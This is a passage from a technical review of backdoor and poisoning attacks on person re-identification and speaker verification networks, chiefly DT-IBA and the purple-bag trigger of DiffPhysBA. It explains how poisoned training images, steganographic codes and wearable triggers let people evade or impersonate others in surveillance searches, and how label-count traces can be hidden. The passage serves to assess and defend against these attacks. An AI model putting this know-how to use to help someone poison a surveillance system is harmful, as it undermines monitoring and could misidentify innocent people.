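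One re-ID result is harder to reconcile with the inference. *DiffPhysBA* uses a fixed purple bag and reports impersonation rates of 69.40% to 94.40% on real-world pictures, for six models trained on Market-1501. Its formal condition compares the triggered picture with ordinary pictures of the target. The rates fit the inference if the target was a training identity or also carried the bag in the gallery, and contradict it otherwise. Until someone establishes which case applies, an assessor should also test a fixed trigger for trigger-to-clean impersonation.

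### Using several triggers to cover unknown people

In *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020) had earlier tried to get around the missing target. They observed that a stranger's voice will probably resemble some group of training voices, even if it resembles no single one closely. They averaged each training speaker's embeddings, sorted the speakers into 20 clusters of similar voices, and gave each cluster its own trigger, a faint tone at a particular frequency. The poisoning rate was 15%. To attack an unknown person's account, they played all 20 tones in turn and counted a success if any passed.

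For comparison, they added one tone to recordings from all the training speakers, hoping to link it to everybody. The table gives the equal error rate (EER), followed by the attack success rate. They define the EER as the average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates on ordinary recordings. "d-vector" and "x-vector" are two network designs, and TIMIT and VoxCeleb are speech datasets.

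| Network and data | Clean model: EER / ASR | One trigger: EER / ASR | Twenty triggers: EER / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 4.3% / 2.5% | 7.7% / 0.0% | 5.3% / 63.5% |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 3.1% / 0.0% | 4.0% / 0.0% | 4.0% / 47.3% |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 12.0% / 4.0% | 21.1% / 99.5% | 13.0% / 52.0% |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 11.3% / 0.8% | 19.7% / 2.5% | 15.7% / 45.0% |

The single trigger failed in three of the four cases. Zhai and colleagues argue that the loss pushes different speakers' embeddings apart, so one trigger can't be close to all of them unless the embeddings move together. They think the embeddings did move together in the fourth case, where the attack almost always worked but the error rate on ordinary recordings rose from 12.0% to 21.1%. An operator who tested that network on clean data would probably reject it.

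The success rates for 20 triggers look less impressive per attempt. If exactly one tone worked for each person successfully attacked, a random tone would succeed 2% to 3% of the time. A system that locked an account after three failures would cut the best result from 63.5% to about 10%. The method may not scale, since Fortier and colleagues say it did not succeed on the much larger VoxCeleb2. The re-ID equivalent would be trying 20 different bags. A camera network doesn't lock anyone out, but the wearer can't tell which bag worked.

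*MASTERKEY* (2023) reports a more successful universal attack on speaker verification. At a poisoning rate of 15%, with poisoned recordings from every training speaker, triggers reached a median similarity of 0.8 to the enrolled speakers. Whether a trigger is accepted still depends on the verification threshold, and the geometric limit on the master-key face attack applies here too. If a large group of people all have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to one point, their average similarity to each other must be at least about 0.64. To accept the trigger but reject strangers, the threshold has to fall in the narrow range between their similarity scores. A re-ID network with this kind of backdoor should therefore give strangers unusually high similarity scores even on clean pictures, which an assessor could check by comparing it with a clean model.

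### Why relabelling shows up in the label counts

Relabelling leaves a trace because re-ID datasets have so few pictures of each person. At a poisoning rate of 5% on Market-1501, the attacker alters about 647 pictures. If all of them get Ben's label, Ben goes from about 17 pictures to 664, almost 40 times the average. Counting the pictures under each label would expose this effect, which Sun and colleagues plot in their 2022 paper. The attacker could keep the count level by removing one of Ben's original pictures for every one added, but only for the first 17 or so.

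Spreading the false labels over many people hides the trace but can leave the attacker unable to choose which identity is matched. When Fortier and colleagues used the same click as the trigger for all 20 target speakers, the network output the intended speaker 5.08% of the time and one of the other 19 targets 94.71% of the time. Random choice among the 20 would give 5%, so the network had learned to associate the click with the group but not with a particular speaker. An attacker who uses one bag as the trigger for hundreds of identities would probably lose control over the match in the same way. Evasion might still work, because every relabelled picture still moves away from its true identity. Sun and colleagues avoid this loss of control in their 2022 attack by giving each target identity a different trigger.

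The attacker also risks being caught because a reviewer who opens Ben's folder will see pictures of other people in it. Clean-label poisoning avoids both traces because the attacker alters only pictures of the target.

### Clean-label poisoning of an image search system

If the labels are correct, the network gains little from learning the trigger, because it can already recognise Ben by his face and clothes. *Backdoor Attack on Hash-based Image Retrieval via Clean-label Data Poisoning* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for a related kind of search. The targeted systems turn each picture into a hash code, a string of 16 to 64 values, each +1 or −1, and rank pictures by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two codes differ.

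Their attack, CIBA, alters 60 pictures in a training set of about 10,000, all from the class that the attacker wants triggered searches to return. It adds two things to each picture. The first is a change too faint for a person to notice, computed with a clean model so as to maximise

λ × (average distance between the altered pictures) + (1 − λ) × (average distance from the originals),

with λ = 0.8. The second is the trigger, a small patch in the corner that Gao and colleagues optimise to resemble the target class in the clean model's codes.

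The first term, which scatters the pictures, is new. Earlier clean-label attacks on classifiers used only the second, which moves pictures away from their class. Gao and colleagues found that pictures altered this way still ended up close to one another, so the network could learn to group them without relying on the patch. Scattering them removes what they have in common apart from the patch, so the patch becomes the easiest way for training to bring them together.

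The worked triplet example shows how similar this is to relabelling. Suppose an invisible change moves a correctly labelled picture of Ben to a point 1.2 from his other pictures and 0.4 from someone else's. The loss is again 1.1. In both cases the picture's position does not match its label, but here the attacker has changed the position rather than the label. Gao and colleagues did not measure this in a re-ID network, so applying it there is an inference.

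The attack's success was measured by a target score, which is mean average precision computed as if the attacker's class were the right answer. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday pictures, the target score with 48-bit codes was 19.2% for a clean model and 54.8% when the poisoned pictures contained only the patch. Moving the pictures away from their class raised it to 68.8%, and scattering them as well raised it to 74.7%. Ordinary search accuracy stayed at about 68%. CIBA's target score reached 90.9% on a dataset of scenes and 63.5% on one of everyday objects.

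Keeping the labels correct weakens the attack. For the target class "yurt", a simple patch with false labels scored 99.80% at a poisoning rate of 5%. At 0.6%, CIBA scored 66.77% and the simple patch with correct labels scored 1.28%. The patch is also visible. When Gao and colleagues faded it in the training pictures until it was barely visible, the best score for "yurt" fell to 41.2%.

The main attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's design. In another test, the attacker had only one design to prepare the images with, but used a larger patch and 90 poisoned images. Networks of three other designs then scored between 35.9% and 62.1%, while clean versions of those three scored no more than 12.5%.

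These numbers apply only partly to re-ID, for two reasons. The target classes are ordinary categories that appear in both the training set and the searchable database, so the target is never missing. The ImageNet training set also has 100 pictures per class, and the attacker alters 60 of them. On Market-1501, a clean-label attacker could alter all of one person's pictures, about 17, or spread the trigger over several people, but spreading it would again make it unclear whom the trigger stands for.

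### Attacks without false labels or a visible trigger

In the more recent *Clean Image May be Dangerous*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attack hash-based search without altering the query. They choose one unaltered picture and calculate how training would change the weights if that picture had the target's label. Then they make small changes to correctly labelled pictures of the target so that training on them changes the weights in nearly the same way. The effect resembles relabelling the chosen picture, although that picture need not be in the training set. They report success rates above 70% with the attacker limited to less than 1% of the training images.

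This is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor in the sense used here, because no pattern can be added to another picture to produce the same effect. In re-ID, a particular photograph of Ana would retrieve Ben. Whether Ana's pictures from other cameras would also retrieve him is an open question. Testing with suspicious bags and hats would not detect this kind of poisoning.

Other attacks need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to bring together the embeddings of altered copies of the same picture, and developers often start from a network pretrained this way. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes attacks that move triggered inputs into a chosen region of the embedding space and can survive fine-tuning. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) studies an attacker who has full knowledge of the network but can only add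 poisoned pictures to an unlabelled training set.

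## An invisible trigger made for each target identity

DT-IBA (Dynamic Triggers Invisible Backdoor Attack), apparently the first backdoor attack designed for person re-ID, computes a new trigger for each target from a picture of that person. By contrast, the speaker-verification attack with 20 tones handled unknown people by trial and error. Sun and colleagues posted DT-IBA as a preprint in November 2022, and *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* published the final version in October 2023. Sun was also the first author of the purple-bag attack, *DiffPhysBA*, which followed in May 2024.

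DT-IBA is the main evidence that an attacker can choose a target who does not appear in the network's training data. Its headline success rate of 97.98% probably measures something narrower than making Ana's picture match Ben's ordinary pictures.

### From a reference picture to a hidden code

Suppose the attacker wants a picture of Ana to match Ben, who was not in the training data. The attacker starts with one picture of Ben, called the reference image. An "identity hashing network", built on a ResNet-101, reduces this image to a 128-bit code. A second network then hides the code in Ana's picture by faintly changing all the pixels.

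Sun and colleagues adapted StegaStamp, an existing system for hiding messages in images (steganography). They trained the second network together with a decoder that recovers the code from the altered image. The training penalised errors in the recovered code and visible differences from the original image.

Ana's picture then looks the same to a person but contains Ben's code. The attacker can hide the same code in a picture of anyone else. The exact pixel changes will differ because they also depend on each picture.

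The attacker doesn't need to know which re-ID network the victim will train. Sun and colleagues trained one generator per dataset and used it to attack every network. They took the test pictures from the same dataset they trained the generator on. A real victim would probably use the network with other cameras, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether the attack still works in that case.

### Training on hundreds of codes

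To poison the training set, Sun and colleagues took pictures of people with even identity numbers and assigned each picture an odd-numbered person as its target. Each poisoned picture contains its target's code and is labeled as that target. The victim then trains a network on the clean and poisoned pictures.

The network could memorise which person a single code stands for, but with hundreds of codes it can reduce the loss more efficiently by learning a general rule that pictures with the same code belong together, whatever the people in them look like. It could then apply this rule to a code it has never encountered, which an attack on unknown people requires. This explanation is an inference from the training setup.

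Sun and colleagues write that their method hardly changes the label counts because it adds only "a few images" to each target. At the poisoning rate of about 37.5% in their main experiments, each target would gain about 13 images, on top of an average of 17, if the altered images were spread evenly over half of the 751 training identities in Market-1501. That is more than a few, though much less conspicuous than thousands of extra images of one person.

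It also means about 13 of the 30 pictures in a target's folder would show somebody else, and a reviewer could see this even though the trigger is invisible.

### Results on nine networks

Sun and colleagues attacked nine networks on each of two datasets. FastReID is an open-source re-ID toolbox, BoT is Luo and colleagues' baseline, and AGW is from Ye and colleagues' survey. MGN and PCB also compare separate parts of the body, and HRNet-18 uses a different underlying network. All figures are percentages, and "rank-10" is the share of triggered queries for which the true person still appears in the top ten results.

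| Network | Market-1501: BA | ASR | Rank-10 | DukeMTMC-reID: BA | ASR | Rank-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastReID, ResNet-50 | 98.10 | 97.98 | 1.07 | 96.10 | 92.77 | 0.27 |
| FastReID, ResNet-101 | 97.18 | 91.86 | 0.50 | 91.56 | 80.43 | 4.67 |
| BoT, ResNet-50 | 98.72 | 99.91 | 0.15 | 95.47 | 93.36 | 0.58 |
| BoT, ResNet-101 | 98.60 | 99.91 | 0.21 | 95.96 | 93.04 | 0.63 |
| AGW, ResNet-50 | 98.99 | 99.91 | 0.15 | 95.92 | 93.36 | 0.18 |
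| AGW, ResNet-101 | 98.87 | 99.91 | 0.09 | 96.01 | 93.36 | 0.27 |
| MGN, ResNet-50 | 97.71 | 99.91 | 0.15 | 93.09 | 86.31 | 0.54 |
| PCB, ResNet-50 | 95.43 | 95.26 | 1.84 | 93.49 | 91.02 | 1.66 |
| HRNet-18 | 96.61 | 85.10 | 9.79 | 98.19 | 91.29 | 0.49 |

On Market-1501, a clean FastReID network with ResNet-50 ranked the true person in the top ten for 98.43% of triggered queries, so the hidden code barely affects a network without the backdoor. For the poisoned network, the figure was 1.07%, a strong evasion result. On DukeMTMC-reID, the code alone does more harm, lowering the clean networks' rank-10 accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points, but the poisoned networks still do far worse.

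The poisoned networks keep most of their ordinary accuracy. The largest loss is on DukeMTMC-reID, where FastReID with ResNet-101 falls from 96.63% to 91.56%, which an operator might notice. HRNet-18 rises from 93.76% to 98.19%. Poisoning is unlikely to improve a network that much, so the gain may reflect a misprint or an unusually poor clean run. Sun and colleagues don't give rank-1 accuracy or mAP for clean queries, so the poisoned networks may have lost more accuracy than the table shows.

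### Comparison with older attacks

Sun and colleagues compared DT-IBA with five attacks designed for image classifiers, all against FastReID on Market-1501 at a poisoning rate of 37.5%:

- BadNets pastes a small patch of pixels into a corner.
- Blended overlays an unrelated picture.
- ReFool adds what looks like a reflection.
- SIG adds a faint, regular brightness pattern.
- WaNet slightly warps the image.

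The comparison covered only evasion, where DT-IBA had the lowest rank-10 accuracy on triggered queries, at 1.07%. Its BA was 0.3 points below that of BadNets.

DT-IBA also came first or second on three measures of how closely a poisoned picture resembles its original. One of them, structural similarity, averages over the whole image, so BadNets scores well on it even though a person can see its patch. All three measures require the original picture, which someone reviewing a downloaded dataset usually doesn't have.

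A separate comparison used BadHash, an attack on image search systems that keeps the labels correct. At a poisoning rate of 38.8%, rank-10 accuracy on triggered queries was 54.25% for FastReID, 56.65% for BoT and 57.42% for AGW, so more than 40% of these queries failed to return the true person in the top ten results. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that BadHash suits networks that output hash codes, which these do not, and keeping the labels correct probably weakened the attack further. Its effect despite these disadvantages suggests that checking labels is not a sufficient defence.

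### What the ablations show

To find out what the hidden code contributes, Sun and colleagues tested two replacements for it in an ablation, both on Market-1501 at a poisoning rate of 38.8%. In the first, they skipped the hashing and added the 2,048 numbers that describe the reference picture directly to the pixels. In the second, they used random noise.

| What the picture contains | BA | ASR | Rank-10, triggered | mAP, triggered |
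|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed description of the target | 97.89% | 12.70% | 12.87% | 9.62% |
| Random noise as the code | 98.66% | 0.83% | 1.22% | 0.57% |
| The target's code | 98.10% | 97.98% | 1.07% | 0.23% |

The random code works as well as the real one for evasion. With 3,368 queries, the difference between 1.22% and 1.07% is about five queries. An attacker who only wants to keep people from being found therefore gains nothing from the identity hashing network.

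Impersonation fails without the target's code, with an ASR of 0.83%, about the chance level for this gallery. Sun and colleagues conclude that the reference picture is necessary, but this may go too far because they do not state whether they drew new noise for every picture or kept one random code per target. If the noise was new each time, no two pictures shared a code, so the test could not show whether the code works because it describes Ben or only because the same code appears in several pictures. Giving each target one fixed random code would distinguish these two explanations.

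The experiment on code length is weak evidence for the first explanation. The ASR was highest at 128 bits and lower at 64 bits and at longer lengths. Sun and colleagues think longer codes damage the picture and 64 bits hold too little information about the target. Ten bits would be enough to number all 750 test identities, so a code that served only as a serial number should not need more than 64. But a shorter code may also be harder for the network to detect, and small differences between training runs could contribute to the differences in ASR.

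When the poisoning rate was raised from 38.8% to 75%, the reported ASR rose from 91.86% to 96.94%, and BA never fell below 96.73%. The lower ASR matches the main result for FastReID with ResNet-101, whereas the main result for ResNet-50 was 97.98%, so this experiment probably used ResNet-101. The even-to-odd rule could not have produced a 75% rate without some change to the procedure, because only about half the training pictures show people with even numbers.

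### Which pictures contain the trigger

The 97.98% could be either a trigger-to-clean rate or a trigger-to-trigger rate. Trigger-to-trigger matching is much easier here because the query and the gallery picture contain the same 128-bit message.

The formal goal has two conditions. Write *T*(*x*, *t*) for a picture *x* with the code of target *t*. For a query *q* and a gallery image *g*, the attack should achieve

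rank(*T*(*q*, *t*), *g*) > *K* if *q* and *g* show the same person, and

rank(*T*(*q*, *t*), *T*(*g*, *t*)) ≤ *K* if they show different people.

The evasion condition uses a clean gallery picture, but the impersonation condition uses a triggered one. The rest of the description is mostly consistent with this. Sun and colleagues write that they inject the codes "into the test set", and that the attacked network retrieves "images of the same target ID with the trigger".

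Other passages suggest the harder test. The threat model describes a network that recognises any triggered picture as the target person, and an illustration shows a triggered picture of one person identified as another, with no trigger on the second person's picture. The notation is also unreliable in places, since the range printed for the target identities used in training is the range of the test identities. But Sun and colleagues kept the formula itself in the final version, so if it is an error, the journal did not catch it.

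The way the code is computed is another reason to favour the easier test. Sun and colleagues write that their hash function is MD5, a standard checksum designed so that even a tiny change in the input produces an unrelated output. Two photographs of Ben would therefore get unrelated codes. If they applied MD5 to the description of Ben, the code contains nothing usable about his appearance, so no network could learn from it what a stranger looks like, and only trigger-to-trigger matching would be possible. However, they also describe training the hashing network to place pictures of the same person close together, which would be pointless if MD5 then scrambled the result. A learned code would leave trigger-to-clean matching possible in principle.

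Five of the nine networks have an ASR of exactly 99.91% on Market-1501, which is three failures in 3,368 queries, and three have exactly 93.36% on DukeMTMC-reID. If each network had to connect a code with a stranger's clothes and build, different designs should make different numbers of mistakes. The identical results indirectly suggest that the task was easy and that the test itself limited the scores, perhaps because a few queries had targets with no eligible gallery picture.

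The evidence suggests that the 97.98% is a trigger-to-trigger rate, so DT-IBA should not count as showing that a triggered picture can match a chosen stranger's ordinary pictures. Sun and colleagues could settle this by repeating the test with a gallery that contains no triggers.

### Whether the true person must disappear

Sun and colleagues define a targeted attack as successful when the true person is absent from the top ten results (evasion) and the target is present. Their printed scoring algorithm is more lenient. In targeted mode, it counts a success if any of the ten results shows the target. It checks for the true person only in the mode that measures evasion. A list with both Ana and Ben would therefore count as a successful impersonation.

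For DT-IBA this makes little difference. With FastReID and ResNet-50, the true person appeared for only 1.07% of triggered queries. Even if the target also appeared for all of those queries, the stricter success rate would be at least 96.91% (97.98% − 1.07%). The same subtraction gives a minimum of 75.31% for HRNet-18 on Market-1501, the lowest of all 18 results. These minimums assume that both measurements used the same gallery, which is unclear from the formal goal.

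The lenient rule matters more for attacks that leave the true person on the list, such as the *DiffPhysBA* test on computer-generated pedestrians. Anyone who reuses the DT-IBA algorithm should add the missing check.

The text also misstates the ASR for evasion as 100% minus BA. With a BA of 98.10%, that would give an ASR of only 1.90%, whereas calculating it from the rank-10 accuracy on triggered queries gives 98.93%.

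### What the attacker would need

The attacker has to get several thousand altered pictures into the training set. Sun and colleagues consider an attacker who publishes a dataset or a trained model for others to download. If the dataset is well known, such as Market-1501, the victim can compare the download with a trusted copy. At a poisoning rate of 37.5%, comparing ten random pictures pixel by pixel would reveal at least one altered picture 99% of the time. An attack on this scale seems most plausible with a new dataset, because the victim has no trusted copy to compare it with.

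Someone who contributes only 1% of Market-1501 is in a much weaker position, with fewer than one picture for every two targets in the main experiments. That may be too few if the network has to learn a general rule about codes. Sun and colleagues state the ASR only for poisoning rates of 38.8% and 75%, so their results don't cover this case.

The attacker also has to edit pictures digitally once the network is in use. Sun and colleagues themselves argue in *DiffPhysBA* that an attacker usually cannot alter the images a surveillance system has captured, and they compare DT-IBA with their newer attack only on digitally edited pictures.

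Evasion is easier to imagine in practice because the attacker may need to edit only the query. If a search service accepts photographs from outsiders, someone could submit an altered picture of Ana so that the search fails to find her. The code would have to survive any compression or resizing by the service. Sun and colleagues tested dataset crops, not uploaded photographs or live video.

Trigger-to-trigger impersonation requires more access, because the attacker would have to alter the query and also put Ben's code into Ben's stored pictures. Someone with that much access could delete or relabel pictures instead, but DT-IBA would be harder to notice because every stored picture would still look right and have its correct label. An operator who looked at the results would see that Ana and Ben are different people, so the attack is better suited to systems that link sightings automatically.

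## Bags, clothing and vehicle markings as physical triggers

Someone who can only walk past a camera needs a trigger they can wear or carry. DT-IBA, the earlier attack by Sun and colleagues, doesn't provide one, because its trigger exists only as changes to pixels. Their later attack, *DiffPhysBA*, which they describe as the first physical backdoor attack on person re-ID, uses a purple shoulder bag as its trigger. The attacker adds the bag to training pictures with image-generation software, and later somebody carries a real one past the camera.

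### What a worn trigger has to survive

A digital trigger can be exactly the same pattern in training and in use, so the network can memorise it. Dao, Doan and Wong, in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, point out that a real object varies in shape, size, position, lighting and colour from one picture to the next. Memorising one pattern is therefore not enough, and the network has to learn to recognise the object.

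A change in viewpoint is probably the hardest of these changes for a bag trigger to survive. If the bag hangs on the left hip, a camera on the right may see only the strap. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* tested physical robustness by printing pictures that contained the trigger and photographing the prints. Sun and colleagues object that a flat print doesn't reproduce how an object looks from different sides.

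A physical trigger loses detail as it gets farther from the camera. If a person 1.70 m tall is 128 pixels high in the image, a 30 cm bag is about 23 pixels high. If the person is only 40 pixels high, the bag is about seven, and enlarging the crop to the network's input size does not restore the lost detail. A large patch of unusual colour should be easier to recognise at low resolution than a logo or a buckle, although evening light can make purple look almost black. Other people and parked cars also hide parts of the body, and a detector that draws its box too high cuts off the shoes.

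The trigger also has to work repeatedly. Suppose the bag is visible in 70% of sightings and the backdoor works in 90% of those. The backdoor then works in 63% of all sightings, and the chance of five successes in a row is only about 10% if the sightings are independent. Each failure gives the system a picture it can match to the wearer's earlier ones.

The attacker trains the backdoor on edited pictures but activates it with a real object. A bag edited into a picture may have edges that are too sharp or lighting that doesn't fit the scene. If the network learns those flaws instead of the bag, the backdoor will work on edited pictures but not when someone carries the real bag.

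### Painting a bag into the training pictures

*DiffPhysBA* tries to narrow this gap. The attacker needs some clean training pictures, such as a public dataset, but doesn't need to know anything about the victim's network. Pose-estimation software finds the joints of the person in each picture, and the attacker uses them to mark a box from the shoulder to the wrist. A diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in small steps, then fills the box. It uses a caption, such as "a purple bag", and a reference photograph, which keeps the bag consistent from picture to picture.

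General-purpose diffusion models can produce something that looks like a pasted cut-out when they edit small, blurry surveillance crops. Sun and colleagues therefore steer the model with an existing re-ID network. At each step *t*, their method takes the unfinished picture *z<sub>t</sub>*, predicts what the finished picture will look like, and passes the prediction to the re-ID network. It then computes a loss, *L*<sub>ReID</sub>, which is low if the network still recognises the original person, both from the whole picture and from horizontal strips of it. The gradient of this loss corrects the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, ε:

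ε̂ = ε(*z<sub>t</sub>*, *t*) + *s*(*t*) × ∇*L*<sub>ReID</sub>,

where *s*(*t*) sets the strength of the correction. The attacker doesn't have to retrain either network.

Sun and colleagues measured what each part contributes by poisoning a PCB network on Market-1501 in three ways and testing it on photographs of people with real bags. Pasting a bag into the box gave an ASR of 43.80%. Using the diffusion model without steering raised this to 57.92%, and adding steering raised it to 69.40%. They ran this comparison only on PCB, which has the lowest physical ASR of the six networks they trained on Market-1501.

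Sun and colleagues say that steering makes the painted bag look more like a real one, but the loss has no term for the bag and only penalises changes that make the wearer harder to recognise. The Fréchet inception distance they report, which measures how far the generated pictures differ from the originals, is nearly the same with steering (0.00571) as without it (0.00574). Another explanation is that steering keeps Ana recognisable, so a network that has to learn a false label for her picture has little except the bag to learn it from. This is speculation, and the distance measure may be too coarse to register a better-looking bag.

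Hats and shoes also worked as triggers, with ASRs of 91.20% and 94.42%, compared with 95.78% for the bag, but Sun and colleagues tested them only on edited pictures. These results are weak evidence of how well a real hat or pair of shoes would work, because the bag's ASR on the same network was 26 points lower in tests with real objects.

### Results on real photographs

For the physical test, Sun and colleagues collected 2,478 images of 141 volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without a purple shoulder bag. They had poisoned 20% of the training images, or about 2,590 for Market-1501. The training data included no images of the volunteers or from the cameras used in the test. Swin and ConvNext are newer general-purpose image networks, and the other four are among the designs that DT-IBA attacked. All figures are percentages, and both rank-10 columns are for queries with the bag.

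| Network | Market-1501: ASR | Rank-10, clean model | Rank-10, poisoned model | MSMT17: ASR | Rank-10, clean model | Rank-10, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 94.40 | 61.19 | 7.46 | 85.58 | 49.81 | 24.72 |
| ConvNext | 91.79 | 52.98 | 11.19 | 84.90 | 39.81 | 22.45 |
| AGW | 82.30 | 15.25 | 6.40 | 89.18 | 46.63 | 21.00 |
| BoT | 84.12 | 19.02 | 6.97 | 69.40 | 46.63 | 43.55 |
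| PCB | 69.40 | 52.42 | 14.18 | 82.26 | 50.19 | 14.90 |
| HRNet-18 | 82.46 | 53.36 | 16.60 | 81.72 | 55.97 | 13.06 |

The abstract reports success rates above 90% "in both the digital and physical domains". On real photographs, only two of the twelve networks reach that level, both trained on Market-1501. On edited pictures, ASR is 96% to 97% for the Market-1501 networks and 87% to 94% for the MSMT17 ones. Physical ASR declined somewhat as the poisoning rate rose, though it stayed above 50%. Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting to the painted bags.

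Sampling error is a minor problem here, much smaller than the uncertainty about what the reported percentages measure. For Swin, ConvNext, PCB and HRNet-18 on Market-1501, every ASR and rank-10 figure corresponds to a whole number out of 536, so the test probably used 536 queries, or about four per volunteer. Even if each volunteer counts as one independent trial, the 95% interval for Swin's 94.40% runs from about 89% to 97%.

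### Does the bag hide the wearer?

For BoT trained on Market-1501, as for the AGW network discussed earlier, most of the apparent evasion is present before poisoning. The clean BoT network finds the person carrying the bag for only 19.02% of queries, and poisoning lowers this by 12 percentage points. Neither clean network is far above the chance level of about 7%, so poisoning cannot add much evasion.

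Swin gives much better evidence. The clean network found the wearer for 61.19% of queries and the poisoned one for 7.46%, about chance level, so poisoning removed roughly seven-eighths of the successes. ConvNext, PCB and HRNet-18 lost between two-thirds and four-fifths of theirs. New cameras or the bag hiding clothes can't easily explain losses this large, because the clean networks were tested on the same pictures.

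Sun and colleagues don't report how often the networks find the volunteers without the bag, so it's unclear how much of the clean Swin network's 39% failure rate comes from unfamiliar cameras and how much from the bag.

BoT trained on MSMT17 is the exception. Its rank-10 accuracy falls only from 46.63% to 43.55%, even though the target appears in 69.40% of the top-ten results.

### Does the bag turn the wearer into someone else?

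The ASR column is harder to interpret because the paper gives no ASR for the clean networks. A purple bag in both people's pictures might be enough for a clean network to match them, since such networks rely heavily on attributes such as clothing. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (2025) exploits that reliance to attack clean models by disrupting the image features that correspond to these attributes.

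An attack's success rate can be misleading without a baseline, as a result from face recognition shows. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognise ten volunteers and tried to make one person in sunglasses pass as another. For one pair of people, this worked 26.21% of the time even with no triggered pictures in the training set. Dao and colleagues think this happened because the target's ordinary glasses resembled the sunglasses. An average over other pairs would have hidden this effect.

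The main text of *DiffPhysBA* also doesn't explain how the attacker relabels the poisoned pictures, so it is unclear whether the attack ties the bag to one person or to many.

Sun and colleagues also tested computer-generated pedestrians, partly to avoid the problem of unfamiliar cameras. They trained Swin and PCB on ClonedPerson, a dataset of virtual people. They then created 1,200 images of 50 characters, modelled with and without a purple bag.

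| Network | ASR, painted bag | Rank-10, painted bag | ASR, modelled bag | Rank-10, modelled bag: clean model | Rank-10, modelled bag: poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 91.33% | 8.75% | 56.01% | 89.81% | 86.34% |
| PCB | 97.01% | 2.84% | 66.44% | 91.20% | 86.81% |

The true person nearly always disappears from the top ten with the painted bag, but evasion fails for both PCB and Swin with the modelled bag. For Swin, the ranking of the wearer's own pictures barely changes, with an mAP of 62.45% for the clean network and 61.68% for the poisoned one.

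This makes the ASR of 56.01% doubtful as well. If the gallery held all 1,200 images, with 24 of each character, a random top ten would contain the target about 18% of the time. A clean network that used the bag as a feature could do considerably better than random if the target also carried one. Poisoning changed Swin's mAP so little that the clean ASR might be close to 56%, which could be checked by running the clean network on the same queries.

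The synthetic result also makes the real-world evasion puzzling. A real bag hides most volunteers from networks that recognise them poorly, but a modelled bag hides hardly anyone from a network that recognises the characters well. Correct matches on unfamiliar cameras may already be so fragile that even a weak response to the bag pushes them out of the top ten. If so, a network trained on an operator's own cameras might resist the bag better than the real-world figures suggest. Alternatively, the modelled bag may have looked less like the painted one than the real bag did.

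### The MSMT17 results and benign accuracy

On Market-1501, poisoning lowers benign accuracy by less than three points. On MSMT17, HRNet-18 falls from 72.40% to 52.57% and AGW from 84.17% to 67.34%, drops that an operator would probably notice when testing the networks before use. The other four networks lose between one and six points. BoT loses the least, and the physical attack is also weakest against it, but one network is too little evidence of a trade-off between benign accuracy and attack strength.

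The MSMT17 figures also show several signs of error. The clean AGW and BoT networks have identical rank-10 accuracy and mAP on the real photographs (46.63% and 17.37%), and clean Swin and ConvNext have identical scores on edited pictures. Two different designs are unlikely to match to two decimal places on both measures, so somebody may have copied a row. The mAP of 86.23% for the poisoned Swin network on real photographs must be a misprint, since three-quarters of those queries have no correct image in the top ten. The same network's physical ASR is 85.58% in the main results but 83.20% in the paper's defence tests. None of this affects the Market-1501 results for Swin, which are the best published evidence that a carried object can hide the person carrying it from a re-ID network.

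### When an ordinary owner of the bag walks past

Anyone carrying the bag can trigger the backdoor in *DiffPhysBA*, including people who bought one in a shop and know nothing about the attack. Dao and colleagues argue that this makes such attacks unattractive in face recognition, because an innocent wearer might set off the backdoor and report it. They therefore designed their own attack to work for only one person.

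One experiment used a fake beard as the trigger, and another used sunglasses. When people other than the intended wearer put on the real trigger, the network misidentified them as the target in 12.5% of cases with the beard and 13.9% with the sunglasses. When the intended wearer used a similar-looking object instead, the beard backdoor wrongly activated in 50.8% of cases and the sunglasses backdoor in 0.7%. Dao and colleagues changed the poisoned pictures to stop the backdoors responding to unintended wearers. This lowered the error rates for those wearers to 3.9% with the beard and 2.5% with the sunglasses, but barely changed the rates for similar objects.

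The fake beard shows that a network can learn a much broader trigger than the attacker intended. Sun and colleagues tested no bags similar to the purple one, so it is unknown how broad its trigger is. An assessor who has found a suspicious bag should therefore also test the same bag in similar colours, as well as a purple jacket or umbrella. If the jacket also activates the backdoor, the trigger may be a patch of purple, and far more people will set it off by accident.

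Accidental activations are also less likely to come to light in re-ID than in face recognition. Someone wrongly refused entry at a door will complain, but a passer-by never learns that a search failed to find them. Only the operator could notice. Suppose the cameras in a station see 50,000 people a day, and one in 1,000 carries a similar bag. A backdoor that responded to 80% of them would misidentify 40 people a day. If the system matched all 40 to one another, it would record them as one person who seems to be in several places at once and looks different in every picture except for the bag.

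Choosing a rare object as the trigger reduces accidental activations, but human observers are more likely to remember it. Sun and colleagues compared their method with an attack that uses attributes pedestrians already have as triggers, and found that the attribute-based attack lowered benign accuracy, presumably because too many ordinary people in the test set had the attribute. A common attribute also causes trouble during training, because correctly labeled clean pictures of other people with the same attribute would weaken the false association.

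### Vehicles

Nobody appears to have published a backdoor attack on vehicle re-ID, including on the usual benchmark datasets, VeRi-776, VehicleID and CityFlow. The nearest work, *Adversarial Attacks on Vehicle Re-Identification* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2021), studies perturbations of the images given to a trained network. How a vehicle backdoor would behave must therefore be inferred from how vehicle re-ID works and from the results on pedestrians. Vehicle and pedestrian re-ID use much the same training losses, so there is no obvious reason why poisoning would fail on vehicles.

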